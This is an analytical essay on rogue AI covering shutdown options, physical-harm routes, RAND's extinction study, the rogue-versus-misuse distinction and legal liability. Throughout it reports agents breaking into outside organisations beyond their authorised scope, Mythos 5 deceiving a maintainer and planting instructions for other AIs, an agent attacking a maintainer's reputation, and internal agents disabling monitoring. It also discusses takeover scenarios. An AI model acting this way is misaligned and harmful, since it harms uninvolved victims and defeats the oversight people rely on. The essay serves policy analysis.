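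A single explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000. Hitting a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land with a strong pulse would therefore take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have fairly good shielding. So the attack might wreck the power grid but spare many of the data centres.

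People would need that grid, and the computers and telephones that depend on it, to deal with whatever was left of the rogue AI. Other nuclear powers might also see the launches as the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could ever be met, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, perhaps releasing specialised AI first, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order would matter because the specialised AI also needs a network to reach its targets. Even combined, the measures might not be enough, and Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential.

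These are poor options for a very bad situation, and we can't judge from them how hard a smaller outbreak would be to stop. A few hundred copies on rented processors would depend on cloud companies, which could close the accounts or cut power to the machines. Vermeer agrees that local measures would probably be better wherever people can identify the machines. Copies of small models on thousands of home computers would be harder to find but also less capable.

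Local measures could be more useful if governments agreed on them in advance. Governments could then act together within hours, and none would have to attempt a worldwide shutdown alone. Cloud and hosting companies would need to be part of the agreement because, as *Signals in the Noise* points out, they can see the traces an escaped agent would leave but are not the ones currently looking for them.

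## How digital action could cause physical harm

A rogue AI that survived on other people's computers could steal money and data, but it would need a way to act on the physical world. It could work through networked industrial equipment, people who follow its instructions, robots and drones, or institutions that already act on its decisions. There is some evidence for each route, though most of it comes from attacks that people directed or from small, harmless tasks.

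### Industrial equipment

Computers open valves, run furnaces and switch power lines, so an intruder who controls the right computer can break the machinery attached to it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, after it had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, tubes that spin very fast to separate one kind of uranium from another. Stuxnet changed their speed while showing the staff normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months.

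Most experts think the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, although neither has officially admitted it. The security company Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core programmers about six months, not counting the people who tested the program and managed the work. The makers also had to know which equipment Iran's Natanz plant used and how its engineers had arranged it. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges very similar to Iran's. Because the plant had no connection to the internet, somebody had to carry the program inside, knowingly or not.

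Stuxnet shows that software can wreck machines, but it is only partial evidence of what an AI system could do, because a state ran the operation. Its makers had spies and spare centrifuges to practise on, which a rogue AI would not have. A rogue AI also couldn't assume that spreading widely would be enough. Stuxnet reached around 100,000 computers and did its damage at Natanz, because its makers had designed it for the equipment there. But they had chosen an unusually difficult target and wanted to stay hidden. A small water company with poor defences would be an easier target, and an attacker that didn't mind being noticed could use much cruder methods.

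Crude attacks may be easier to recover from. When Russian military hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours.

By early 2026, an unknown attacker had used Claude and GPT models in a campaign that included an intrusion at a Mexican water and drainage utility, according to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems. A person directed the attack, so it was misuse rather than rogue AI. But WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the AI identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target without being explicitly asked to look for one, then tried to get in and failed.

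An AI agent that broke into an industrial plant's computer systems would still have to work out how to do damage and how to get past the plant's staff and safety equipment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI can break into an uninvolved company without a person choosing the target. It is still conjecture that an agent could then cause serious physical damage by itself.

### People who are paid, persuaded or deceived

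An AI system without a body can recruit people to do physical tasks for it. In the well-known story of GPT-4 recruiting a TaskRabbit worker, a researcher had to browse the web for the model. By 2026, agents could recruit people with much less help.

Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses as an experiment, signed a three-year lease on an empty shop in San Francisco. It put an agent called Luna in charge of turning the shop into a profitable business and gave it a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents advertised for a barista at a café, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

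According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the AI manager, Luna, gave one worker months of warnings and extra training, and recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules. People at Andon Labs, which legally employed the workers and guaranteed their pay, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna shows that an agent can recruit and manage people when a real company provides the money and contracts, but an escaped agent wouldn't have that support.

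An escaped agent could hire people through an online marketplace to carry out physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Other jobs advertised on the site included counting pigeons and playing exhibition badminton.

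Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 advertisements visible on the site on one day that month and found that software had posted 99 of them, about a third. They also found six kinds of abuse, including fraudulent accounts, impersonation and reconnaissance, typically priced at $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspicious advertisements with one false alarm, but the site had no such rules.

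Mehta and Deshkumar can't say how many of the 99 advertisers that used software were agents acting on their own initiative, since a person can also post through software. One account was named "Cursor Agent" and advertised pieces of a larger job, which suggests an agent, but they couldn't rule out a human behind it. Workers would have found it even harder to tell, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including all 99 that used software.

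An agent could divide a harmful plan into tasks that each look harmless. Workers on RentAHuman see only their own task, so nobody would have to agree to the whole plan. Advertisements drew a median of 29 applicants, but 35 of the 37 marked as completed had no record of anyone filling the job. An agent would need far more reliable help to carry out a complicated plan, and the study found no harmful plan divided in this way.

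Agents can also send people somewhere by mistake. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home without his knowledge. The article is mainly about an agent that ordered 72 eggs nobody wanted. In these cases, permission to act and a mistake about what the user wanted were enough to cause the problem, even without a hostile aim.

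An AI could also persuade people to act without paying them. In a lawsuit that Fortune (2026) reported in March, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided his son, Jonathan Gavalas, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. The mission was part of a series of delusions that ended in the son's suicide, according to the lawsuit. If a court accepted all of these allegations, they would show that a chatbot can influence what a vulnerable person does in the physical world, but not that Gemini had a goal of its own. Persuading someone who is alert and suspicious is harder. The software maintainer, for example, refused Mythos 5's code.

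### Robots and drones

An AI system could use robots to act in the physical world without asking people to do it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones and household machines, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It says the attacker could be a foreign state, a criminal group or a rogue AGI.

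In one worst-case scenario, robots and driverless vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads that emergency services need. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of America's container shipping capacity. The skilled workers needed for repairs might also be scarce, because robots would have taken over many of their jobs.

Part of this has a precedent. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a moving Jeep from miles away. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles, which shows that one flaw can affect many machines at once. But Miller and Valasek were skilled and had spent a long time studying one type of car. The port attack is hypothetical, and Vermeer and colleagues give no example of an AI system taking over a fleet of robots by itself.

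The harm a hijacked robot could do depends on its body. A robot vacuum cleaner can't do much, whereas a humanoid robot that walks well, handles tools and carries a powerful computer could do a lot. Vermeer and colleagues therefore recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. They also suggest accepting software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and giving people a secure way to shut robots down. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and the researchers found few, if any, broad restrictions that would have no economic cost.

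### Institutions that hand over decisions

An AI system can cause physical harm without breaking into anything if people already follow its recommendations. Staff at a ministry will move supplies, and staff at a company will change a machine's settings, because the instruction came from the system they normally use.

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined three ways that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision to use them. AI could deceive the people who decide, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the systems involved, if safeguards had weakened by then.

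Giving an AI system control over military decisions requires no new abilities and no hacking, so the main protection is a government's decision not to do it. This makes it important that Trump and Xi agreed, according to Bessent, that people should stay involved in those decisions. But a person can be involved and still approve everything the system recommends.

This route has much less direct evidence than the others. The defence ministry that loses control of its supplies is a hypothetical case from Bollinger's team. Luna's shop is real but tiny, and people made the final decision on the dismissal. The outage at Amazon Web Services shows that an agent with too much authority can do real damage, though only to software. The same could probably happen with physical equipment, but these cases don't show how often it would happen or how bad the damage would be.

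### RAND's study of extinction

The same RAND report examined whether AI could use any of these routes to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

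| Scenario | What it would take | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The launch of the world's 12,000 or so warheads | A cataclysm, but some people would probably survive |
| Pathogens | Diseases that killed almost everyone they reached, and then some way to reach isolated communities | They couldn't say whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out |
| Changes to the atmosphere | Secret production of enormous quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases | The Earth could become uninhabitable, but AI's part in this was unclear |

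Human extinction is very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disaster would have to spare fewer than one person in two million. Many of the last survivors would have deliberately isolated themselves. Nuclear weapons would not cause extinction because people are too spread out, and because even a very large nuclear war would probably put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

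The team couldn't rule out extinction in the other two scenarios because nothing in them was physically impossible. It concluded that the gases in the atmosphere scenario presented "a true extinction threat", whoever released them. It also noted that disasters could combine. A disease would not need to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres, and a small surviving population might not get through the next natural catastrophe.

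For any of this to succeed, the team thought an AI would need all of four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which makes careless agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face less worrying. But this does less to address the argument from instrumental goals. The AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi might still pursue extinction to remove people who could switch it off. People could also die as a side effect of something outside the three scenarios, such as heat and pollution from an industry that AI systems had expanded for their own purposes.

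The study's standard also excludes many disasters that most people would want to prevent. A nuclear war that killed billions, for example, would count as a failed attempt at extinction. Vermeer still takes such disasters seriously and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases and better monitoring for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI was responsible. He opposes stopping AI development because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger.

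### An AI that needs people

The fourth requirement is the basis of a popular counterargument. An essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says that for a present-day AI system, murdering all humans "is suicide". A system that killed everyone would soon stop working, because people run the power stations, repair the cables and make the chips.

The essay puts the lifetime of the specialised processors that run AI at about five to seven years. If they lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, a sixth would fail each year and half would be gone after three. The electricity would probably fail much sooner. Making new processors requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few key companies at each step and a lot of knowledge that exists only in engineers' heads. RAND's researchers similarly wrote that, in a pandemic, the infrastructure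 AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

This is a strong argument against an AI deliberately killing everyone with anything like today's technology, but a much weaker one against smaller disasters. An attack that killed thousands of people in one city would leave nearly all the world's power stations and chip factories running.

The argument that an AI would not kill people it depends on also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. A system that wanted resources for the long term would have a reason to protect those people, but one that only wanted to finish a short-term task might not. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents were willing to end their own runs early for the sake of the group's experiments, so dependence on electricity would hardly have deterred them. An AI that did understand its dependence could also try to control people instead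 of killing them. Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that AI systems might take over and keep robust control while still needing people for physical work.

### What better robots would change

Cotra's newsletter defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems, together with their machines and factories, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. They would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and build new data centres. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

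Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, trace this difference to a few practical questions:

- *Hands.* Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects their software is the main limit. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, since picking something up without crushing it takes a very good sense of touch.
- *Repairs.* A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't much of a replacement for a worker. Lee saw delivery robots working well on a university campus six years ago and expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't.
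- *Unwritten knowledge.* If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error.

Lee has repeatedly seen robots arrive late, which is a good reason for caution about Cotra's ten-year forecast. Her forecast rests only partly on humanoid robots, though. She also thinks very capable AI might direct research into tiny self-copying machines that use biology instead of steel, and neither she nor Lee can say much about how soon that could happen.

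The argument that AI depends on people may weaken before AI becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. If robots and automation reduced that to a few thousand, an AI would need only a small group that it could pay, threaten or win over, rather than a functioning society. Lee doubts the number could fall so low before robots can do nearly everything, because jobs that need someone on site, such as fixing a broken machine at a mine in Chile, are spread all over the world.

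Vermeer and colleagues discuss robots mainly as weapons, but a machine that can move around freely and use tools could also repair a power station. Such robots would weaken the argument in two ways, by giving an AI a way to do harm and by reducing what it would lose if it harmed the people who do such work now. Of RAND's four requirements, better robots would help an AI meet the second and fourth and reduce its need for the third.

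Their advice to favour specialised machines would therefore have a second benefit, because AI systems would still need people for everything the machines couldn't do. Lee expects the market to move that way for a while anyway. A robot bolted to a factory floor, with a person to bring it parts, is usually cheaper than a humanoid that can fetch them itself.

### The missing steps

Chin, like Dubber and Lazar, criticizes accounts of AI catastrophe as vague. Chin proposes identifying a hazard, an event and a consequence, then describing the steps that connect them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In this example, a malicious person does the physical work. If no such person is involved, the account also needs to include how the AI would get that work done.

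An AI agent could cause limited physical harm without intending to. While working on a difficult task, it might break into a company unrelated to the task, as an agent did in July 2026. It might then find industrial controls and recognise them as important, as the AI in the Mexican attack did. If it got into them, which that AI failed to do, it could change something it didn't understand, and equipment could break or people could get hurt before staff took over by hand. Only the steps after it recognises the controls are conjecture.

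The complaint is much harder to answer for a takeover. RAND's study spelled out the steps to extinction and found that they required abilities no present system has. Cotra is specific about the early stages of her path through an AI company, but much less so about how the agents would seize military power. She doesn't explain who would guard the bases or load the weapons, or why soldiers would keep following orders once they suspected where the orders came from. The soldiers might not suspect, because the orders would arrive through the usual channels and look normal, but this is an assumption about how institutions will work in a few years.

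An AI system attempting a takeover would start with no hands, no legal standing and a power supply that people control. People who expect a takeover sometimes argue that nobody can list the moves of a more capable opponent, just as a beginner can't say how a chess champion will win but should still expect to lose. Chess players start with the same pieces, however, so the comparison only works if the AI can first acquire some of what it lacks. Whether it could depends partly on things researchers can measure, such as how many robots there are and how well they work. Cotra has proposed examining the whole AI supply chain, from mines to data centres, to find out how many people it still needs and how quickly that number is falling.

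## How rogue AI differs from misuse by people

Suppose an AI agent belonging to a company that collects unpaid medical bills breaks into a hospital's computers, copies thousands of patient records and disables the appointment system. Hospital staff would have much the same damage to repair whether a person told the agent to do this or it acted on its own. But the cause affects whom the police should look for, whether the agent is likely to do it again, and who should pay.

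### One break-in with four possible causes

- *Ordered.* The company's owner tells the agent to steal the records so that the owner can sell them. This is misuse.
- *Hijacked.* A criminal with no connection to the company feeds the agent false instructions, and it steals the records for the criminal.
- *Shortcut.* The owner asks the agent to settle 40 disputed bills by Friday. The hospital is slow to send the paperwork, so the agent breaks in to get it and damages the appointment system on the way.
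- *Lasting aim.* The agent wants money to rent computers that its owner doesn't know about. It would have stolen something valuable whatever job it had.

The shortcut and the lasting aim are both rogue AI, because nobody authorised the agent to break in.

| | Ordered | Hijacked | Shortcut | Lasting aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended the harm? | The owner | The criminal | Nobody | No person, though the agent may have planned it |
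| Who can stop it? | The owner, or the company hosting the model | The owner, after noticing | The owner, probably by cancelling the task | The owner, if every copy runs on machines the owner controls |
| Do threats of punishment help? | Yes, if the police can reach the owner | Yes, if the police can identify the criminal | Only by making the owner and developer more careful | Only in the same way, and until the agent escapes |
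| What evidence would show the cause? | The owner's instructions, or money from a sale | Planted text that the agent read just before it changed course | The agent leaves the hospital alone if it can get the paperwork properly | The agent carries on after the task ends, or fresh copies do the same on other jobs |
| Who is answerable? | The owner | The criminal, and perhaps a careless owner | The owner and perhaps the developer | The same people, if anyone can trace the agent to them |

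Punishment is a much better deterrent for people than for agents. An agent can obey a rule without fearing anything. For example, a plain prohibition in Mythos 5's notes, with no penalty attached, stopped most of its attacks. An agent with a lasting aim might treat the threat of a shutdown as a reason to hide.

The threat of punishing people can still help when none of them meant any harm. The owner and the developer decide how much access to give the agent and how closely to monitor it, and a company that expects to pay for its agent's break-ins has a reason to test the agent first. The threat stops working if the agent escapes and supports itself, because nobody is running it anymore.

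It may also seem unfair to blame people for something they neither wanted nor expected. Dubber and Lazar cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap" because no person can justly be held responsible for what the weapons do, and the machines aren't moral agents. In the shortcut case the gap looks fairly small, since the owner set the deadline and gave the agent its tools. The gap is wider in the case of the lasting aim. If that aim came from training in a way nobody could have predicted, the owner has a decent excuse and the developer has a weaker one.

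The form of rogue AI with the most real examples is an agent taking an unauthorized shortcut to its assigned goal. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a rogue agent needn't be malicious and "may simply pursue its assigned goal using methods that exceed its authorized scope". UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer to complete the challenge it had been set. No disclosed incident clearly involves an AI with a lasting aim.

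### Finding the cause

The hospital's own logs might look the same in all four versions. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them is in the agent's instructions and reasoning, which the owner or the company hosting the model would hold. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq. RAND's exercise suggested that a wrong guess at that stage can be harmful, because the best response to one attacker may be the worst response to another.

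People involved in the hospital break-in would also have reasons to give a false explanation. An owner who ordered the theft could delete the order and blame the agent. An owner whose agent took a shortcut might prefer to blame a hijacker, because being a victim looks better than being careless. The agent's own explanation might be no more reliable.

Investigators could resolve some of this uncertainty by rerunning the agent in a simulated hospital from just before the break-in, removing one suspected cause at a time. If the agent stops attacking when they remove a suspicious email, that suggests hijacking, whereas stopping when they supply the missing paperwork suggests a shortcut. They would need many runs because agents don't do the same thing every time. A model that recognised the simulation might also behave unusually well. Investigators would need access to the same model, which is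 easy to get if anyone can download it but difficult if only its developer has it.

Malicious instructions planted for an AI system to follow don't prove that a person was responsible, because a rogue AI could also have planted them. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 had tried to leave malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. If one of those systems had done so, a rogue AI would have hijacked it.

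### Three cases near the line

ChaosGPT, the 2023 agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity, was a weak attempt at misuse rather than a case of rogue AI, because it was pursuing the aim its operator had given it. It would have gone rogue if, for example, its operator had told it to stop and it had kept going. A destructive aim isn't enough to make a system rogue, and it isn't required either, since the system in the shortcut case had an innocent aim.

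Anthropic described a much more capable misuse of AI in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

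That campaign was still misuse, because people chose the targets and made the main decisions, and Claude's work served their goals. The share of work an AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether it has gone rogue. The campaign would have been misuse even if people had done only 1% of the work, as long as they still chose the targets. Claude sometimes failed its operators, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, but this was unreliability, not a sign that it was pursuing other goals.

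An agent's attack on a developer's reputation in February 2026 is harder to classify. The agent had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. But the operator had given the agent a combative personality and very little supervision.

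If the operator was telling the truth, the agent was rogue in a minor way, since it took an unapproved, hostile step to get its code accepted. If the operator ordered the post, it was misuse. An operator who had ordered it would have a reason to deny it, so the denial is weak evidence. A complete record of the messages between operator and agent would be much better evidence, provided the operator hadn't edited it.

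In an intermediate case, the operator never asks for an attack but sets the agent up in a way that makes one likely. This would be rogue AI under the definition used here, but most of the blame would still belong to the operator. Similarly, an owner who trains a dog to be aggressive and then lets it run loose is mostly to blame for an attack, even if the dog chooses whom to bite.

### Releasing a rogue AI on purpose

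Somebody could also build a catastrophically dangerous AI system deliberately. Bengio thinks this would be the fastest route to one once people know how to build it, although he also describes a broader set of routes in which nobody intends the result. Some people already want to kill on a large scale, out of hatred, a cult's beliefs or a psychotic episode, but they are rare and usually lack the means. Public instructions and cheap hardware could give them the means. Bengio contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes a huge amount of money and expertise to build and destroys only one city or region.

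In this case a person intends the harm, as in misuse, but may be unable or unwilling to stop it after the release. Punishment would probably do little to deter someone who expected to die along with everybody else, though it could still deter people who might help, such as a supplier of computing power. Arresting the person would prevent the attack if it happened before the release, but might achieve nothing afterwards.

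A system released in this way isn't rogue under the definition used here, as long as it does what its creator wanted. Bengio's definition includes it because he sorts systems by the danger they pose, whatever their builders intended. His approach is more useful for stopping the system, but the definition based on authorisation is more useful for preventing the next one, because it separates would-be killers, who have to be found and restrained, from careless developers, who need better testing.

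Misuse could also become rogue behavior if an AI system went beyond the harm its user intended. Bengio points out that people will probably be able to give such systems goals in ordinary language, even if the systems understand those goals imperfectly. A person who wanted to harm one group might release a system that interpreted the group too broadly and attacked people outside it. The military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar describe could also go rogue by continuing their attacks after the state that released them had agreed to a ceasefire.

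### How common each one is

Misuse appears to be far more common than rogue AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

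Neither warning included a total. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives one of the few counts, from Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches, though not all, probably involved AI.

Known cases without a human attacker are much rarer, though more common than the headlines suggest. Anthropic has disclosed four, Meta has confirmed one, and UK AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of its test runs. OpenAI has had many more. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more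 than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Some of those incidents affected outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases at the software package distributor RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and the German website DseWiki. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and Bonta alleges that some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

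These add up to roughly a hundred known incidents, although one company may count as an "incident" what another counts as a "run". The comparison with misuse is also skewed because people discover the two in different ways. Victims report break-ins and usually assume a criminal is responsible, while developers find rogue agents by searching their own logs. If a small company's agent broke into a hospital and the company kept poor logs, the police would probably record an unsolved crime, and the case would count as suspected misuse if anyone noticed signs of AI.

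The recorded number of rogue cases is therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Independent experts who advise the European Commission are also concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Still, only an enormous undercount would close the gap with misuse by people. Most known rogue cases also happened while companies were testing or training models, often with safeguards switched off, whereas criminals attack real targets on purpose every day.

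A hospital deciding how to spend its security budget should therefore worry mainly about people. It probably doesn't have to choose between guarding against people and guarding against rogue AI, because most of the same precautions work against both. Britain's cyber agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and UK AISI gave organisations similar advice after its own incident.

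AI developers have to prepare for rogue AI and misuse separately. Filters that block hacking requests are aimed at customers who might misuse a model. Developers turn these filters off in some tests to find out what the model can do, and most of the known rogue attacks happened in such tests. During these tests, developers have to rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

### Who intended it, in criminal law

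Criminal hacking laws are written for hackers who know what they are doing. Just Security explains that most ordinary crimes in the United States require the accused to have acted knowingly, which means they were aware of the relevant facts, even if they didn't know the act was illegal. An owner who orders an AI agent to steal hospital records clearly meets this test, as does a criminal who hijacks an agent.

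The shortcut case is much harder to prosecute. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. A company can be guilty of a crime its employees commit on its behalf, but this "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to another article on Mondaq. An AI agent can't supply that intent. In the article's example, a small trading company lets an agent trade while its human traders are away. If the agent broke the law, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone at the company with wrongful intent.

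*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the possible liability of companies under this statute as an open question after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer will depend partly on what people knew and when. Suppose the owner of the billing company learns on Monday that the agent has been breaking into hospitals' systems, and lets it continue until Friday. The owner didn't order the break-ins, but can hardly claim to have known nothing about those that happened after Monday. American courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it, so an owner who says "get me those records" and deliberately doesn't ask how may not escape liability either.

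British law has a similar difficulty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, long before anyone expected agents that could find and exploit weaknesses by themselves. The firm sees a possible gap and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm should itself be a crime. Such an offence would cover the shortcut without requiring proof of the agent's intent. It could also punish people for harm that experts could not have predicted at the time, so much would depend on how the law defined recklessness.

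### Who pays, in civil law

Civil law can deal more easily with cases that have no human hacker, because liability often depends only on whether someone was careless or caused the harm. California has gone further, and since January 2026 a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The suit may have trouble because the state's hacking law, under which it was filed, applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system or causes someone else to enter it. Although the new rule removes an excuse, it doesn't obviously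 prove that OpenAI knew.

Bonta's suit avoids this problem. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, so he doesn't need to show that anyone at the company meant to attack Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He is making the argument about shifting blame in court. Yet his case also depends on the agents having acted without orders, since he accuses OpenAI of failing to contain them.

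Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is an awkward defence against a claim that the attack was foreseeable, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He is seeking a court order to change those practices as well, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

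### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that provide AI models, so it matters less under the Act whether the attacker was a person or a machine. The European Commission's examples of "systemic risks" from the most advanced models include large cyberattacks that a model makes possible and a model's escape from human control. Providers of those models have to assess and reduce both.

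The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

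Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies' best defence may be that the attacks happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to this work. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test.

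An unnamed Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

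The exemption for work done before a model's release may also depend on which model was running. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model, but a small share ran on a public product, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the European market in July, the exemption would be harder to apply to those agents.

Apollo Research argues that the Act could also cover systems a company uses only internally, because deploying a system inside the company may count as putting it into service. This argument may not apply to a system that is only being tested, like the one in OpenAI's test, but it applies better to agents that do a company's daily work. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

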